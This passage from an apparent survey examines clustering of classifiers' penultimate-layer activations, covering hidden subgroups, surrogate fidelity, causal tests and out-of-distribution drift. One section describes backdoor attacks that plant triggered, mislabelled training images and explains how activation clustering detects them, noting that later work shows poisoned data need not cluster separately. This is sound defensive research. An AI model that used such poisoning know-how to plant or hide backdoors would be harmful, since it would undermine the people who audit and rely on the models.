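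Such a warning can understate the problem when the clusters are mixed. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's accuracy was 76.8 per cent on its worst cluster but 63.3 per cent on the worst real subgroup. The worst-cluster figure was still much closer to the subgroup figure than the overall accuracy of 97.3 per cent was.

Sohoni and colleagues also tried clustering the activations of BiT, a separate network trained on a very large collection of images. On CelebA, one BiT cluster contained 68 per cent of the blond men with a precision of 93 per cent, and retraining on the BiT clusters raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3 per cent. They ran k-means directly on BiT's 2,048 activations, so it can find meaningful subgroups without compressing the activations first. On the other three datasets, clustering BiT's activations worked less well than clustering the classifier's own. Because the BiT clusters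 come from BiT's activations, they don't show that the hair-colour classifier itself represents blond men separately.

### Finding poisoned training data

Clustering within a class can also expose training images that someone has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds images with a small trigger and a false label to the training data. The trained network then works normally on images without the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues looked for the tampered images in the last hidden layer in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They reasoned that a network can give a normal speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should show in the activations.

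"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" reduces each class's activation vectors to ten components and runs k-means with two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, this separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97 per cent accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels reached only 58.6 per cent, so it matters that the clustering uses the network's activations rather than the images themselves. In the paper's tests on traffic signs and film reviews, accuracy was 100 per cent.

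K-means with k = 2 returns two clusters for clean classes as well, so one still has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues compared several ways:

- **Retraining**: leave out one cluster, train a new network and let it classify the missing images. In one poisoned digit class, the new network assigned 90 per cent of them to the digit they really showed and 1 per cent to their false label. For a clean version of the class, 96 per cent went to the given label.
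- **Relative size**: clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while most poisoned classes split close to the true proportion of poisoned images.
- **Silhouette**: two clusters usually fit poisoned classes better than clean ones, but the ranges overlapped slightly.

They found retraining the most reliable. It checks each cluster against evidence that k-means did not use, and the same check would be sensible for other subgroups.

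In a further test, Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. K-means separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.9 per cent accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. The legitimate sevens, eights and nines were much less well separated from one another, and they suspected this was because the network had never been trained to tell them apart.

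This need not contradict Yang and colleagues' recovery of merged classes, because the networks and the dimension reduction differed, and t-SNE can reveal even a weak separation. Poisoned images, unlike ordinary subgroups, are also kept apart partly by the labels, because a poisoned four looks like the legitimate fours, which the network has learned to distinguish from the merged class. Later work, surveyed in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), showed that poisoned data need not form a separate cluster.

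### How much variety do the centres cover?

The methods above look for one particular group, whereas Gautam and colleagues examined how much of the variety within a class the KMEx prototypes show. They counted how many of the 40 yes-or-no attributes annotated in the CelebA portraits appeared among the training images nearest to the prototypes.

KMEx's attribute count kept rising as prototypes were added, while ProtoPNet's stopped at 32 once it had 12 or more prototypes. The correlations between attributes in KMEx's prototype images also came closer to those in the full training set as the number of prototypes grew.

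Some of this increase would happen with any growing set of portraits. An attribute found in 5 per cent of portraits has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 20 random ones, and an 87 per cent chance among 40. Comparing the centres with equally many random portraits would show how much the clustering adds. An attribute can also appear by accident, since the portrait nearest to a centre may show a hat even if most people in the cluster don't wear one. Checking this would require computing the precision and recall of whole clusters, as Sohoni and colleagues did.

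### Recent work on subgroups and errors

Many recent methods cluster features from an outside model instead of the classifier's own activations. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) combines such features with the classifier's predictions in a Gaussian mixture. The outside model's features help identify properties unrelated to the task, such as artefacts in an image, while the predictions add information about the task.

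*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Clustering features from a general, non-medical model gave 15 subgroups, in which the share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8 to 61 per cent. Across subgroups based on recorded information such as demographics, the share ranged only from 10 to 24 per cent. The clusters captured differences between patients that the records did not, but the classifier's penultimate layer may not contain the same groups.

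*AIA²* (2026) clusters texts by both their content and the model's predictions. It joins a content vector from a separate encoder to the model's predicted probabilities, with a weight that sets the influence of the predictions. It uses both because clustering by content alone ignores what the model does, and clustering by predictions alone groups unrelated texts together.

Some methods use the classifier's own internal features. According to *CASPER* (2026), Olesen and colleagues compress features from the classifier's penultimate layer with a small additional layer, which they train on the original classification task so that it keeps the information relevant to predictions. Ordinary compression can keep large but irrelevant variation. Training on the task avoids this, but it may also discard subgroups that make no difference to the class. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies Gaussian mixtures to networks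 that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the class from them. Its clusters group errors by the concepts the network got wrong, which makes them easier to interpret than clusters of unnamed activations.

Garg and colleagues find subgroups without clustering. They send correctly classified training images down one branch of a tree and misclassified ones down another, and train further classifiers for the branches. On Waterbirds, 82 per cent of landbirds on water ended up in branches for difficult images, and on CelebA 73 per cent of blond men did. They also calculate that if the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of images and a network follows the background 98 per cent of the time, about 72 per cent of its errors would be birds on the wrong background. When a network fails this badly on a rare group, a list of its mistakes may therefore be as informative as a set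 of clusters.

Clusters are more useful when the network classifies every subgroup correctly, because there are then no mistakes to list. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a layer trained on five labels contained information about ten classes, which clustering could recover with the help of t-SNE. One centre for each merged class should still be enough to reproduce that network's decisions, so we cannot tell from such groups alone whether the network uses the difference between them.

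## Do the centres show what the classifier relies on?

Because the final layer is linear, we can work out exactly which differences between activation vectors could change a decision. But k-means groups the vectors by the size of their differences, whether or not those differences could change a decision.

### The directions that can change a decision

Only the differences between class scores matter to a decision. For classes c and j, the difference is

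(w_c − w_j) · h + b_c − b_j.

Moving h at right angles to w_c − w_j leaves the difference between the logits of classes c and j unchanged. With C classes, every weight difference can be built from the C − 1 differences w_2 − w_1, …, w_C − w_1, because w_c − w_j = (w_c − w_1) − (w_j − w_1). These C − 1 differences span the decision subspace, which therefore has at most C − 1 dimensions.

In a ResNet34 with ten classes, that is at most 9 of 512 dimensions. If the ten weight vectors are linearly independent, movement in 502 of the other dimensions does not change any score, and movement in the remaining one changes all ten scores by the same amount. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about any layer that reduces the number of dimensions. Two inputs to such a layer produce the same output if they differ only in a component that the weights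 map to zero.

With enough classes, h may have no component that the classifier ignores. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) discusses an image network with 1,000 classes and activation vectors of 768 entries, where the weights can span the whole space. Even in that network, the confidence for a single image, meaning the probability given to the winning class, responds to small movements of h in one direction, which varies from image to image, and hardly at all to small movements in the other 767.

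Now split each vector into a part Ph inside the decision subspace and a part Qh at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

‖h − μ‖² = ‖P(h − μ)‖² + ‖Q(h − μ)‖²,

so the k-means cost φ is the sum of a part that can matter to decisions and a part that cannot. K-means treats the two alike. If a split along an ignored direction lowers φ by 100 and a split between two classes lowers it by 99, the ignored direction wins. Training usually pushes the classes far apart, which is why k-means often finds them anyway.

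### Four activation vectors

Suppose four images have the activation vectors (1, 5), (1, −5), (−1, 5) and (−1, −5), and the classifier uses only the sign of the first number. It outputs A for the first two images and B for the other two.

Pooled k-means with two clusters splits the images on the second number, because this gives φ = 4, whereas splitting on the first would give φ = 100. The centres are (0, 5) and (0, −5). Each cluster contains one A and one B, so whichever class we assign to it, the surrogate's fidelity to the classifier is 50 per cent, no better than chance.

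Class-wise clustering with two centres per class gives each of the four training vectors its own centre, and fidelity is 100 per cent. The surrogate also agrees with the classifier on every other possible input, because the boundary between the A centres and the B centres is exactly where the first number is zero.

But the four prototypes show two kinds of A and two kinds of B, a distinction the classifier ignores. The two kinds of A are 10 apart, while the classes are only 2 apart. If the second number recorded the weather, the prototypes would be A in sunshine, A in rain, B in sunshine and B in rain, and a person looking at them could easily conclude that the weather matters to the classifier. Whether the weather appears in the prototypes depends on how many centres someone chose. With one centre per class, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it would disappear and fidelity would still be perfect.

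*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between information that a system represents and information that its later computations use. In neuroscience, for example, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but they can use only some of these parts to predict how people will categorise it.

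### Clustering only what the classifier can use

An obvious remedy is to remove the ignored directions before clustering. If D is the matrix whose rows are the C − 1 weight differences, and these are independent, the projection onto the decision subspace is

P = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D,

and one runs k-means on the vectors Ph. In the example, P keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. Two pooled clusters then separate A from B perfectly.

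Another option is to cluster the class scores after subtracting each list's average from its scores. Without the subtraction, k-means can group images by the general level of their scores, as it did with (1, 0), (0, 1), (9, 8) and (8, 9). After subtraction, two of these lists become (0.5, −0.5) and the other two become (−0.5, 0.5), so two clusters recover them all. This would be worth trying on the hair-colour network from the Cluster Paths experiments, where five clusters of unadjusted scores were too few to reproduce the answers well.

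Both remedies lose information that people often want. With two classes, the decision subspace is a single line, and a centre's position on it shows only how strongly the network favours one class. Sohoni and colleagues clustered this number for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the clusters matched the subgroups poorly. The position also combines everything that influences the decision, so a gull that the network recognises by its bill can have the same position as one that it recognises by the sea behind it. Clustering the full vectors might have separated them.

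Scores can also contain information irrelevant to the question. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that take images and text. The researchers asked each model whether an object was in a picture, then tried to recover other facts about the picture from the scores for the first word of the answer. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise had been added to the image. From a longer list of high scores, the researchers could also recover the size and material of a sphere when the question had mentioned only its colour. These models have a score for every word or word piece they can output, so their scores can hold much more irrelevant information than the ten scores of an ordinary classifier.

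Variation that barely affects a decision can still help someone judge whether to trust it. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions of greatest variance from the activation vectors, then measured how far the remainder was from the remainder for correctly classified training images in the predicted class. They combined this distance with the network's confidence to rank its answers from most to least reliable. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, this ranking was at least as good as ranking by confidence alone.

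### A feature can matter a lot and vary little

In the four-vector example, a large difference between vectors has no effect on the classifier's decisions. A classifier can also depend on a difference too small to change how k-means groups the vectors.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studied this with networks trained to output two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular entry. The hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each fact had its own output, and the final layer had the same kind of task for both. After training, the networks got both facts right on every test input, so they must have been computing both.

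The penultimate layer nevertheless represented them very unequally. In Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5 per cent. For a feature with two values, the share of variance it explains is

(φ_1 − φ_feature) / φ_1,

where φ_1 is the total squared distance with a single centre and φ_feature is the total with one centre for each value of the feature. Splitting the vectors by the easy feature would therefore lower φ by more than half, and splitting them by the hard one would lower it by a twentieth. Two clusters would almost certainly follow the easy feature. A surrogate built from them would reproduce one of the network's outputs and do no better than chance on the other. Adding centres need not help soon, because the hard feature competes with everything else that makes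 up the remaining variance.

Compressing the vectors first can make this worse. Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions of greatest variance, and the vectors formed two distinct clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When they kept only these two directions, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four directions to beat chance. The nonlinear method t-SNE did somewhat better with a single easy feature, but the hard feature became difficult to find once there were enough easy ones.

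Easy features take up more variance partly because networks learn them first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which can spread the feature's variance over more directions. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

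The bias doesn't always favour easy features, so one cannot correct for it by assuming that it does. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. Some simple networks ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Giving all small differences more weight wouldn't work either. According to the 2025 paper, a network with two yes-or-no outputs can use at most two directions of its penultimate layer, so most of the low-variance directions are also irrelevant.

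In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that a change in one layer need not alter the network's function, because the next layer can compensate. Replacing every h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and every w_c by (A⁻¹)ᵀw_c leaves all the scores the same but can change the clusters completely. Ordinary networks allow fewer such changes, but they do allow some, such as the rescaling of hidden units described above.

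### The coloured-patch experiment

Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a cue in images to test whether clusters can expose it. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, adding a coloured patch to about 90 per cent of the images, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network classified 96.5 per cent of similar test images correctly. When they chose the patch colours at random, accuracy dropped to 54 per cent.

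They then clustered the activations of four layers, ending with the output layer, and grouped images that fell into the same cluster in every layer. Three groups contained nearly all of the 10,000 images.

| Images in the group | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | many colours, about 80 to 90 images of each |

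In the first two groups, colour and animal nearly coincide, but the exceptions show that the clusters follow colour. Of the 52 cats in the first group, at least 50 must have had blue patches, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs in the second must have had red ones. So at least 86 images were grouped by patch colour rather than species, and at most three were grouped the other way. The third group also supports this, since the clusters did not separate cats from dogs when the patch was neither red nor blue.

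This shows how the network arranges its activations. It doesn't by itself show that the network's answers depend on patch colour, because clusters can follow something the classifier ignores, as they do in the four-vector example. The clusters are somewhat more closely connected to the answers here, since one of the four layers is the output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their cluster paths as statistical correlations, not causal evidence.

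Randomising the colours of the patches, while leaving the animals unchanged, reduced accuracy from 96.5 to 54 per cent. The network must therefore have relied on the patches and learned very little about the animals. This test did not require the clusters, but they could have suggested testing colour if nobody had known about the patches.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report that the share of images belonging to the majority class of their cluster fell from 96 to 54 per cent. This drop does not show that the classifier relies on colour, because it would also have happened in a network whose clusters followed colour but whose answers did not. Their gradient heatmaps are better evidence because they show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For red and blue patches, nearly all the sensitivity was inside the patch.

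A useful control would be a network trained on randomly coloured patches, which would not help it classify. If its clusters also followed colour, we would know that such clusters can form even when the network does not rely on the patches.

### Prototypes built from relevance scores

Another approach is to change what one clusters. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, replace each activation with a relevance score, which estimates how much the activation contributed to the score of a given class. In the penultimate layer, the simplest such estimate for entry i is the activation times its weight,

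r_i = h_i · w_{c,i}.

In the four-vector example, let the weights for A be (1, 0). The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) then both have the relevance scores (1, 0), so the difference in weather disappears. However, an entry with the same large weight for every class gets a high relevance score without affecting any decision. Using the weight differences w_c − w_j instead would fix this.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of prototype on 20 ImageNet classes. They fitted Gaussian mixtures for each class, where others use k-means, and averaged the results over several layers. To measure faithfulness, they found the prototype nearest to an image, switched off that prototype's most important units one by one, and recorded how far the score of the image's class fell. They also measured coverage, which is how well new images can be sorted into the right class using the prototypes of eight related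 classes, such as different cats.

| Network | Faithfulness, relevance | Faithfulness, mean activation | Coverage, relevance (%) | Coverage, mean activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 56.4 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 66.5 | 41.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 71.3 | 36.1 |

Relevance improves faithfulness by 10, 8 and 25 per cent. The improvement is consistent but modest, and on VGG-16 it shrinks to about 3 per cent when each unit's maximum activation is used instead of its mean. So the units that are highly active for a class are generally also units the network uses for it. The differences in coverage are much larger, but coverage measures how well the prototypes separate similar classes, and activations could separate them using features the network doesn't rely on.

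The faithfulness measure is limited because it records only the fall in one class's score. If the other classes' scores fall just as much, the decision stays the same. Using more prototypes gave a more detailed picture of each class but did not significantly increase faithfulness, so it did not clearly give a better account of what the network needs to recognise the class.

Relevance revealed some suspicious cues. For the class "carton", the prototype's most relevant feature was a watermark with Chinese characters on many of the training images. In a cluster of unusual images showing cats sitting in cartons, the network used features of the cats to predict "carton".

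### Tests that would establish reliance

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by the evidence they need. Observing that two things go together supports a claim about association. Claiming that one affects the other requires changing the first and watching the second. Clustering alone is observation, so it can only support claims about association. There are three natural ways to go further, and they differ in how much they can prove.

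One test replaces an activation vector h with its cluster centre μ and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. In the last hidden layer, this test adds almost nothing to what fidelity already measures. If each centre is labelled with the class the network gives it, the network's answer for the centre is the same as the surrogate's answer for the image. If the vectors are also clustered separately within each class the network predicts, the test cannot fail on the vectors used to compute the centres, because the average of vectors in one decision region also lies in that region.

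Recording how much the differences between scores change is more informative. If they hardly change, the variation within clusters has little effect even on the network's confidence. This result still doesn't show whether the differences between clusters matter. For example, with four centres for the four vectors, the replacement changes nothing, and the weather is still irrelevant. The test is also stronger when more layers follow, as in the Transformers that Friedman and colleagues studied, because all of those layers then compute from the substitute.

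**Moving along the difference between two centres.** Let μ_a and μ_b be two centres, and shift an activation vector from h to h + t(μ_b − μ_a). The difference between the scores of classes c and j then changes by

t (w_c − w_j) · (μ_b − μ_a).

The centres (1, 5) and (1, −5) differ by (0, −10). With weights (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, the weight difference is (2, 0). The dot product of these two differences is zero, so moving from one centre to the other doesn't affect the classifier's decision. The centres (1, 5) and (−1, 5) differ by (−2, 0), which gives a dot product of −4. Moving from the first to the second changes A's score minus B's from 2 to −2, so the decision changes from A to B.

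This calculation needs only the centres and the weights, not the images. Five centres per class give ten pairs in each class, and a computer can calculate the effect of each pair on every rival class in a fraction of a second. Anyone presenting several prototypes of a class could include these numbers. If all the numbers for a pair are zero, the difference between its two centres cannot affect the decision. If any are not, the classifier responds to something that differs between the clusters, although it may not be what a person notices. For example, a person might notice that one cluster shows gulls at sea and the other shows gulls on land, when the clusters might also differ in the size of the birds.

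Lampinen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by subtracting the average vector for inputs without a feature from the average for inputs with it, then adding multiples of the difference to the activations. Moving along the easy feature's direction changed the network's answer about the easy feature for every input and did not change its answers about the hard feature. Moving along the hard feature's direction changed only the answers about the hard feature, unless the shift was extremely large. A much smaller shift was enough to change the answers about the hard feature, so the distance between two groups is a poor guide to how much the difference between them affects the network's answers.

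The direction has to come from the centres. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that searching for a direction that changes the output can produce an illusion. For example, suppose a classifier's score is the second of two numbers, and two inputs have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both score 0, so the difference between them is irrelevant to the score. But if the second input is given the first one's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1), its vector becomes (0, 1), which scores 1. The intervention changed the output by changing the second number, which was the same for both inputs. If the two vectors are the centres, moving along the difference between them, (2, 0), correctly leaves the score at 0.

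*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) applies a related test to language models. It groups possible continuations of a text into clusters, strengthens or weakens the internal features associated with each cluster's most typical member, and measures whether the model's preference shifts towards or away from that cluster's continuations. It uses clusters that k-means finds from meaning alone as a comparison.

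**Changing the suspected feature in the input**, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler did when they randomised the patches, is the only one of these tests that can show that the network relies on something in the image, such as a patch or a background. This is because the other two start from activations and leave out the encoder. The result applies only to the images tested and the changes made. A clumsy edit may also alter something else, such as the lighting at the edge of the bird.

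A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If the network still classifies a gull as a waterbird after someone replaces the sea with a forest, it may not use the background, or the bill alone may have been enough. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside networks, where later components can partly make up for one that researchers have switched off. This cannot happen after the penultimate layer, because only the linear classifier follows it, but cues in the image can still make up for one another.

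Changing the input can also move an image to another cluster and change the answer for separate reasons. Suppose that replacing the background turns the activation vector (1, 5) into (−1, −5). With two pooled clusters, the image changes cluster because of the second number, while the answer changes from A to B because of the first. Looking only at the clusters and answers, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the difference between the clusters caused the answer to change. The researcher can avoid this mistake by combining the last two tests, first changing the image and then shifting the original activation vector along the difference between the two centres. Here the shift is (0, −10), and the answer stays A.

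Even several successful tests together support only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention shows an effect under the conditions tested, but does not show that the mechanism found is the only one. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually test features they have already found by methods such as clustering. If clustering missed a feature, none of these tests will reveal it.

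### What people read into the nearest images

Most people will see only the training images nearest to a centre, not its numbers, and will ask themselves what the images have in common.

Photographs from a cluster can easily mislead readers about what the classifier relies on. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water, so nine picked at random have a 63 per cent chance of all being on water (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). A row of nine waterbirds on water is therefore weak evidence that k-means grouped them by background, and even weaker evidence that the network uses the background. Showing a random row from the same class next to it would help, because only what differs between the rows can be specific to the cluster.

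For Kroeger and Bindschaedler's hair-colour network, one group of grey-haired people consisted of men with dark-grey hair in formal suits, including one whom the network had misclassified. They concluded that clothing and hair shade had very likely guided the decision. They may be right, but older men in portraits of celebrities often wear suits, so the group could look like this even if the network did not use clothing. Editing the suits out of the pictures would help test whether it did.

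A deeper problem arises if inputs that the encoder represents as similar don't look similar to us. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this for ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes and shows people the matching parts. In one experiment, they took photographs in which the network had matched a bird's head to a head prototype, and changed the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score, and still classified the bird correctly.

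The other experiment involved no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species and strongly compressed the images of 100 of them, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. The network learned to use the traces of compression. When it was given the uncompressed version of a test photograph, which looks practically the same to a person, the photograph's similarity to the prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The prototype was displayed as a picture of part of a bird, so nobody looking at it could have guessed that compression mattered.

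These experiments used learned prototypes for parts of images, and k-means centres for whole images might be more or less sensitive. But both are shown as photographs, which contain far more than the encoder has used. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this problem less serious for birds, where people can spot an absurd match, than for medical images, where they often can't. They found that training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

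### Is the surrogate its own explanation?

In reply to much of this, defenders of prototype models argue that a model that classifies an image by its nearest centre doesn't need a separate explanation, which might be wrong, because it uses the distances to the centres to decide. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, ProtoPNet's creators called its reasoning transparent and human-like for this reason. Gautam and colleagues likewise call KMEx a self-explainable model.

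The reply is correct about the surrogate's own last step. If the surrogate outputs "waterbird", then a waterbird centre was nearest, which one can check by measuring the distances. This is the real reason for the output, though the compression experiment shows how little a person may learn about the image from it.

The reply does not automatically extend to the original network. Suppose that, in the four-vector example, (1, −5) was missing when the centres were computed, leaving (1, 5) for A, and (−1, 5) and (−1, −5) for B. The surrogate still agrees with the network on all three remaining vectors. Given (1, −5), it outputs B, because the vector is at a distance of 2 from (−1, −5) and 10 from (1, 5). That explains the surrogate's decision accurately, but the network doesn't use these distances, and it outputs A because the first number is positive.

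One could defend the surrogate by arguing that the network is also a prototype model. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) treats the final layer's weight vectors as prototypes, one per class, with which the network compares each activation vector h. On this view, a surrogate with one centre per class describes the network's last step correctly to the extent that its centres lead to the same comparisons as the weights. Under full neural collapse with suitable constants, the comparisons are the same for every possible h, so the defence succeeds.

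Most networks do not reach that state, and Boubekki and Clemmensen found centres and weights pointing in quite different directions. The defence also fails when a class has several centres. The network has a single weight vector for each class, so its last step does not choose between two centres of the same class. For example, the surrogate may label a gull a waterbird because it resembles the gulls at sea and not the gulls on land. The network's last step also decides whether the gull is a waterbird, but not which group of gulls it resembles.

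Using the surrogate in place of the network avoids the problem. This may sacrifice little accuracy, since KMEx was almost as accurate as the network it replaced. The centres are then the decision rule, so what the old linear classifier relied on no longer matters. However, the encoder is still the same. If it turns a patch of colour into a large difference between activation vectors, that difference will also be present in the new model, which may rely on it more than the old one did.

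## Does the summary hold for unfamiliar inputs?

A network trained on daytime photographs of gulls and sparrows may later receive drawings, night-time pictures or photographs of birds from another continent. The network and the cluster centres both give an answer for any activation vector, but k-means fitted the centres to one collection of images. The two may agree on that collection and still disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from it systematically.

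### How old centres fail on new inputs

The nearest-centre rule assigns every input to a centre, even when none is close. In the two-entry bird example, the class-wise centres are (4, 1) and (8, 9) for waterbirds and (1, 1) and (1, 9) for landbirds, and every training vector lies within a distance of 1 of its centre. Suppose a new kind of photograph has the vector (4, 30). Its nearest centre is (1, 9), at a distance of 21.2, slightly closer than (8, 9) at 21.4. The surrogate therefore outputs "landbird", while the network, whose output doesn't depend on the second entry, outputs "waterbird". The training images around (1, 9) would also show birds that hardly resemble the new image.

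In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) say k-means has the advantage that replacing a vector with its nearest centre always gives a result close to familiar data. But when an input is unfamiliar, this replacement also removes whatever made it unfamiliar.

Rare features cause a different problem because they barely move a cluster's centre. If a feature adds the vector d to a share p of the activation vectors in a cluster, it moves the centre by p · d. For example, a feature that shifts 1 per cent of the vectors by 10 moves the centre by 0.1. If every image in a new collection has the feature but otherwise resembles the original images, their average activation vector will lie about 9.9 from the old centre.

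Average fidelity is a poor guide to how well the surrogate matches the network on images with an unfamiliar feature. Suppose the two agree on 99.5 per cent of images without the feature and 50 per cent of images with it. Average fidelity is then 99 per cent if 1 per cent of images have the feature, and 75 per cent if half do, although neither model has changed.

### Clustering inside a bracket-matching network

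Friedman and colleagues tested how well simplified networks match the originals on new inputs. They trained small Transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. They scored the networks only on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their matching opening brackets.

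A Transformer finds earlier symbols using a mechanism called attention. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more that key's position contributes to the next step. These networks had two layers, each with one attention mechanism. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth, and the second used it to find the matching bracket.

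Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and clustered each set separately with k-means. They then replaced every key and query with its nearest cluster centre and left the rest of the network unchanged. In an example with 16 clusters, most query clusters corresponded to a nesting depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggested a simple account of the network, in which each position attends to a bracket at its own depth.

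They compared the original and simplified networks on three kinds of string:

- **Familiar patterns**, which had occurred in training with other kinds of bracket. The original networks were perfectly accurate on held-out strings like these, and the clustered versions matched them fairly well.
- **New patterns** with no more than 10 levels. The original networks were almost perfect, but the clustered versions agreed with them less often.
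- **Deeper nesting** than in training. The original networks were right about 75 per cent of the time, and agreement was again lower than on familiar patterns.

The paper plots these clustering results but gives no percentages. It also compares how the original and simplified networks distribute attention, and finds the same drop.

The summary probably does worse on deeper strings partly because no centre exists for the new depths, so their vectors have to join clusters of shallower brackets. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including deeper strings in the clustering might help. But missing centres cannot explain the drop on strings with new patterns, because the centres already cover every depth in those strings. The clusters may also be too coarse. Some could mix brackets whose depths differ by two levels, which may do little harm in simple strings but matter in more complicated ones.

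The strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than the training strings, so some of the drop may come from length and difficulty. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. A surrogate can therefore do worse on ordinary new data than on a convenient test set.

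They also applied clustering to SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "turn thrice" that a network must translate into actions. There was no discernible drop in agreement when the test commands combined the verb "jump" with other words in new ways, and a small but consistent drop when the sequences were longer than in training. Earlier work had found that networks place "jump" among the other verbs when they handle these new commands well, so its vectors may fall into familiar clusters.

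Other experiments in the paper reduced the number of dimensions instead of clustering. With only four dimensions, the simplified bracket network agreed with the original on nearly 100 per cent of familiar patterns, but on considerably fewer new ones. The paper's test on computer code used only this method. For networks trained on Java, agreement with the simplified versions was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java.

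None of these experiments clustered a classifier's penultimate layer, where the drop may be much smaller if there are a few well-separated classes. A misplaced key can make a Transformer attend to the wrong bracket, and the error carries into all later steps. In a classifier, only the linear layer follows the penultimate layer, and replacing a vector with its centre often leaves it on the same side of the boundary. But the drop probably has two causes that can affect any set of centres. K-means fits the centres to a limited collection of vectors, and averaging removes small differences that the network may use.

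### Clusters under noise, rotation and shifting

Kroeger and Bindschaedler, in the Cluster Paths experiments, altered portraits and checked whether each image stayed in the same clusters. For a path through L layers, they define agreement as

1 − (number of layers where the cluster changes) / L,

and average this over all images. The next table gives their results for the hair-colour network.

| Alteration | Path agreement (%) | Accuracy (%) |
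|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation up to 0.10 | at least 97 | at least 99 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotation setting of 10 degrees | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Enlarging or shrinking by up to 10% | 90.8 | 95.5 |
| Shifting by up to 5% of the image size | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| The last three together | 77.4 | 90.4 |

"Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of images for which the network gives the same answer as it did for the unaltered version, because it starts at 100 per cent even though the network classifies only about 87 per cent of test images correctly. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, path agreement falls below 40 per cent and accuracy drops to 73 per cent.

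Many paths can change even when agreement is 90 per cent. Each path has four layers, so an image changes cluster in 0.4 layers on average. If each affected image changes in only one layer, 40 per cent of all images have a new path.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the results as an early warning that the network's internal representation is drifting before its answers change. The numbers also fit a less worrying explanation. One class region can contain several clusters, and an image near the border between two of them can change cluster after a tiny movement that doesn't affect the answer. Some cluster changes are even desirable, because a good surrogate should change its answer when the network does.

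Path agreement therefore doesn't measure whether the surrogate still matches the network on the altered images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report a fidelity of about 90 per cent for unaltered images. To test the altered ones, one would give them to both models and compute fidelity again.

### Rare paths as a warning

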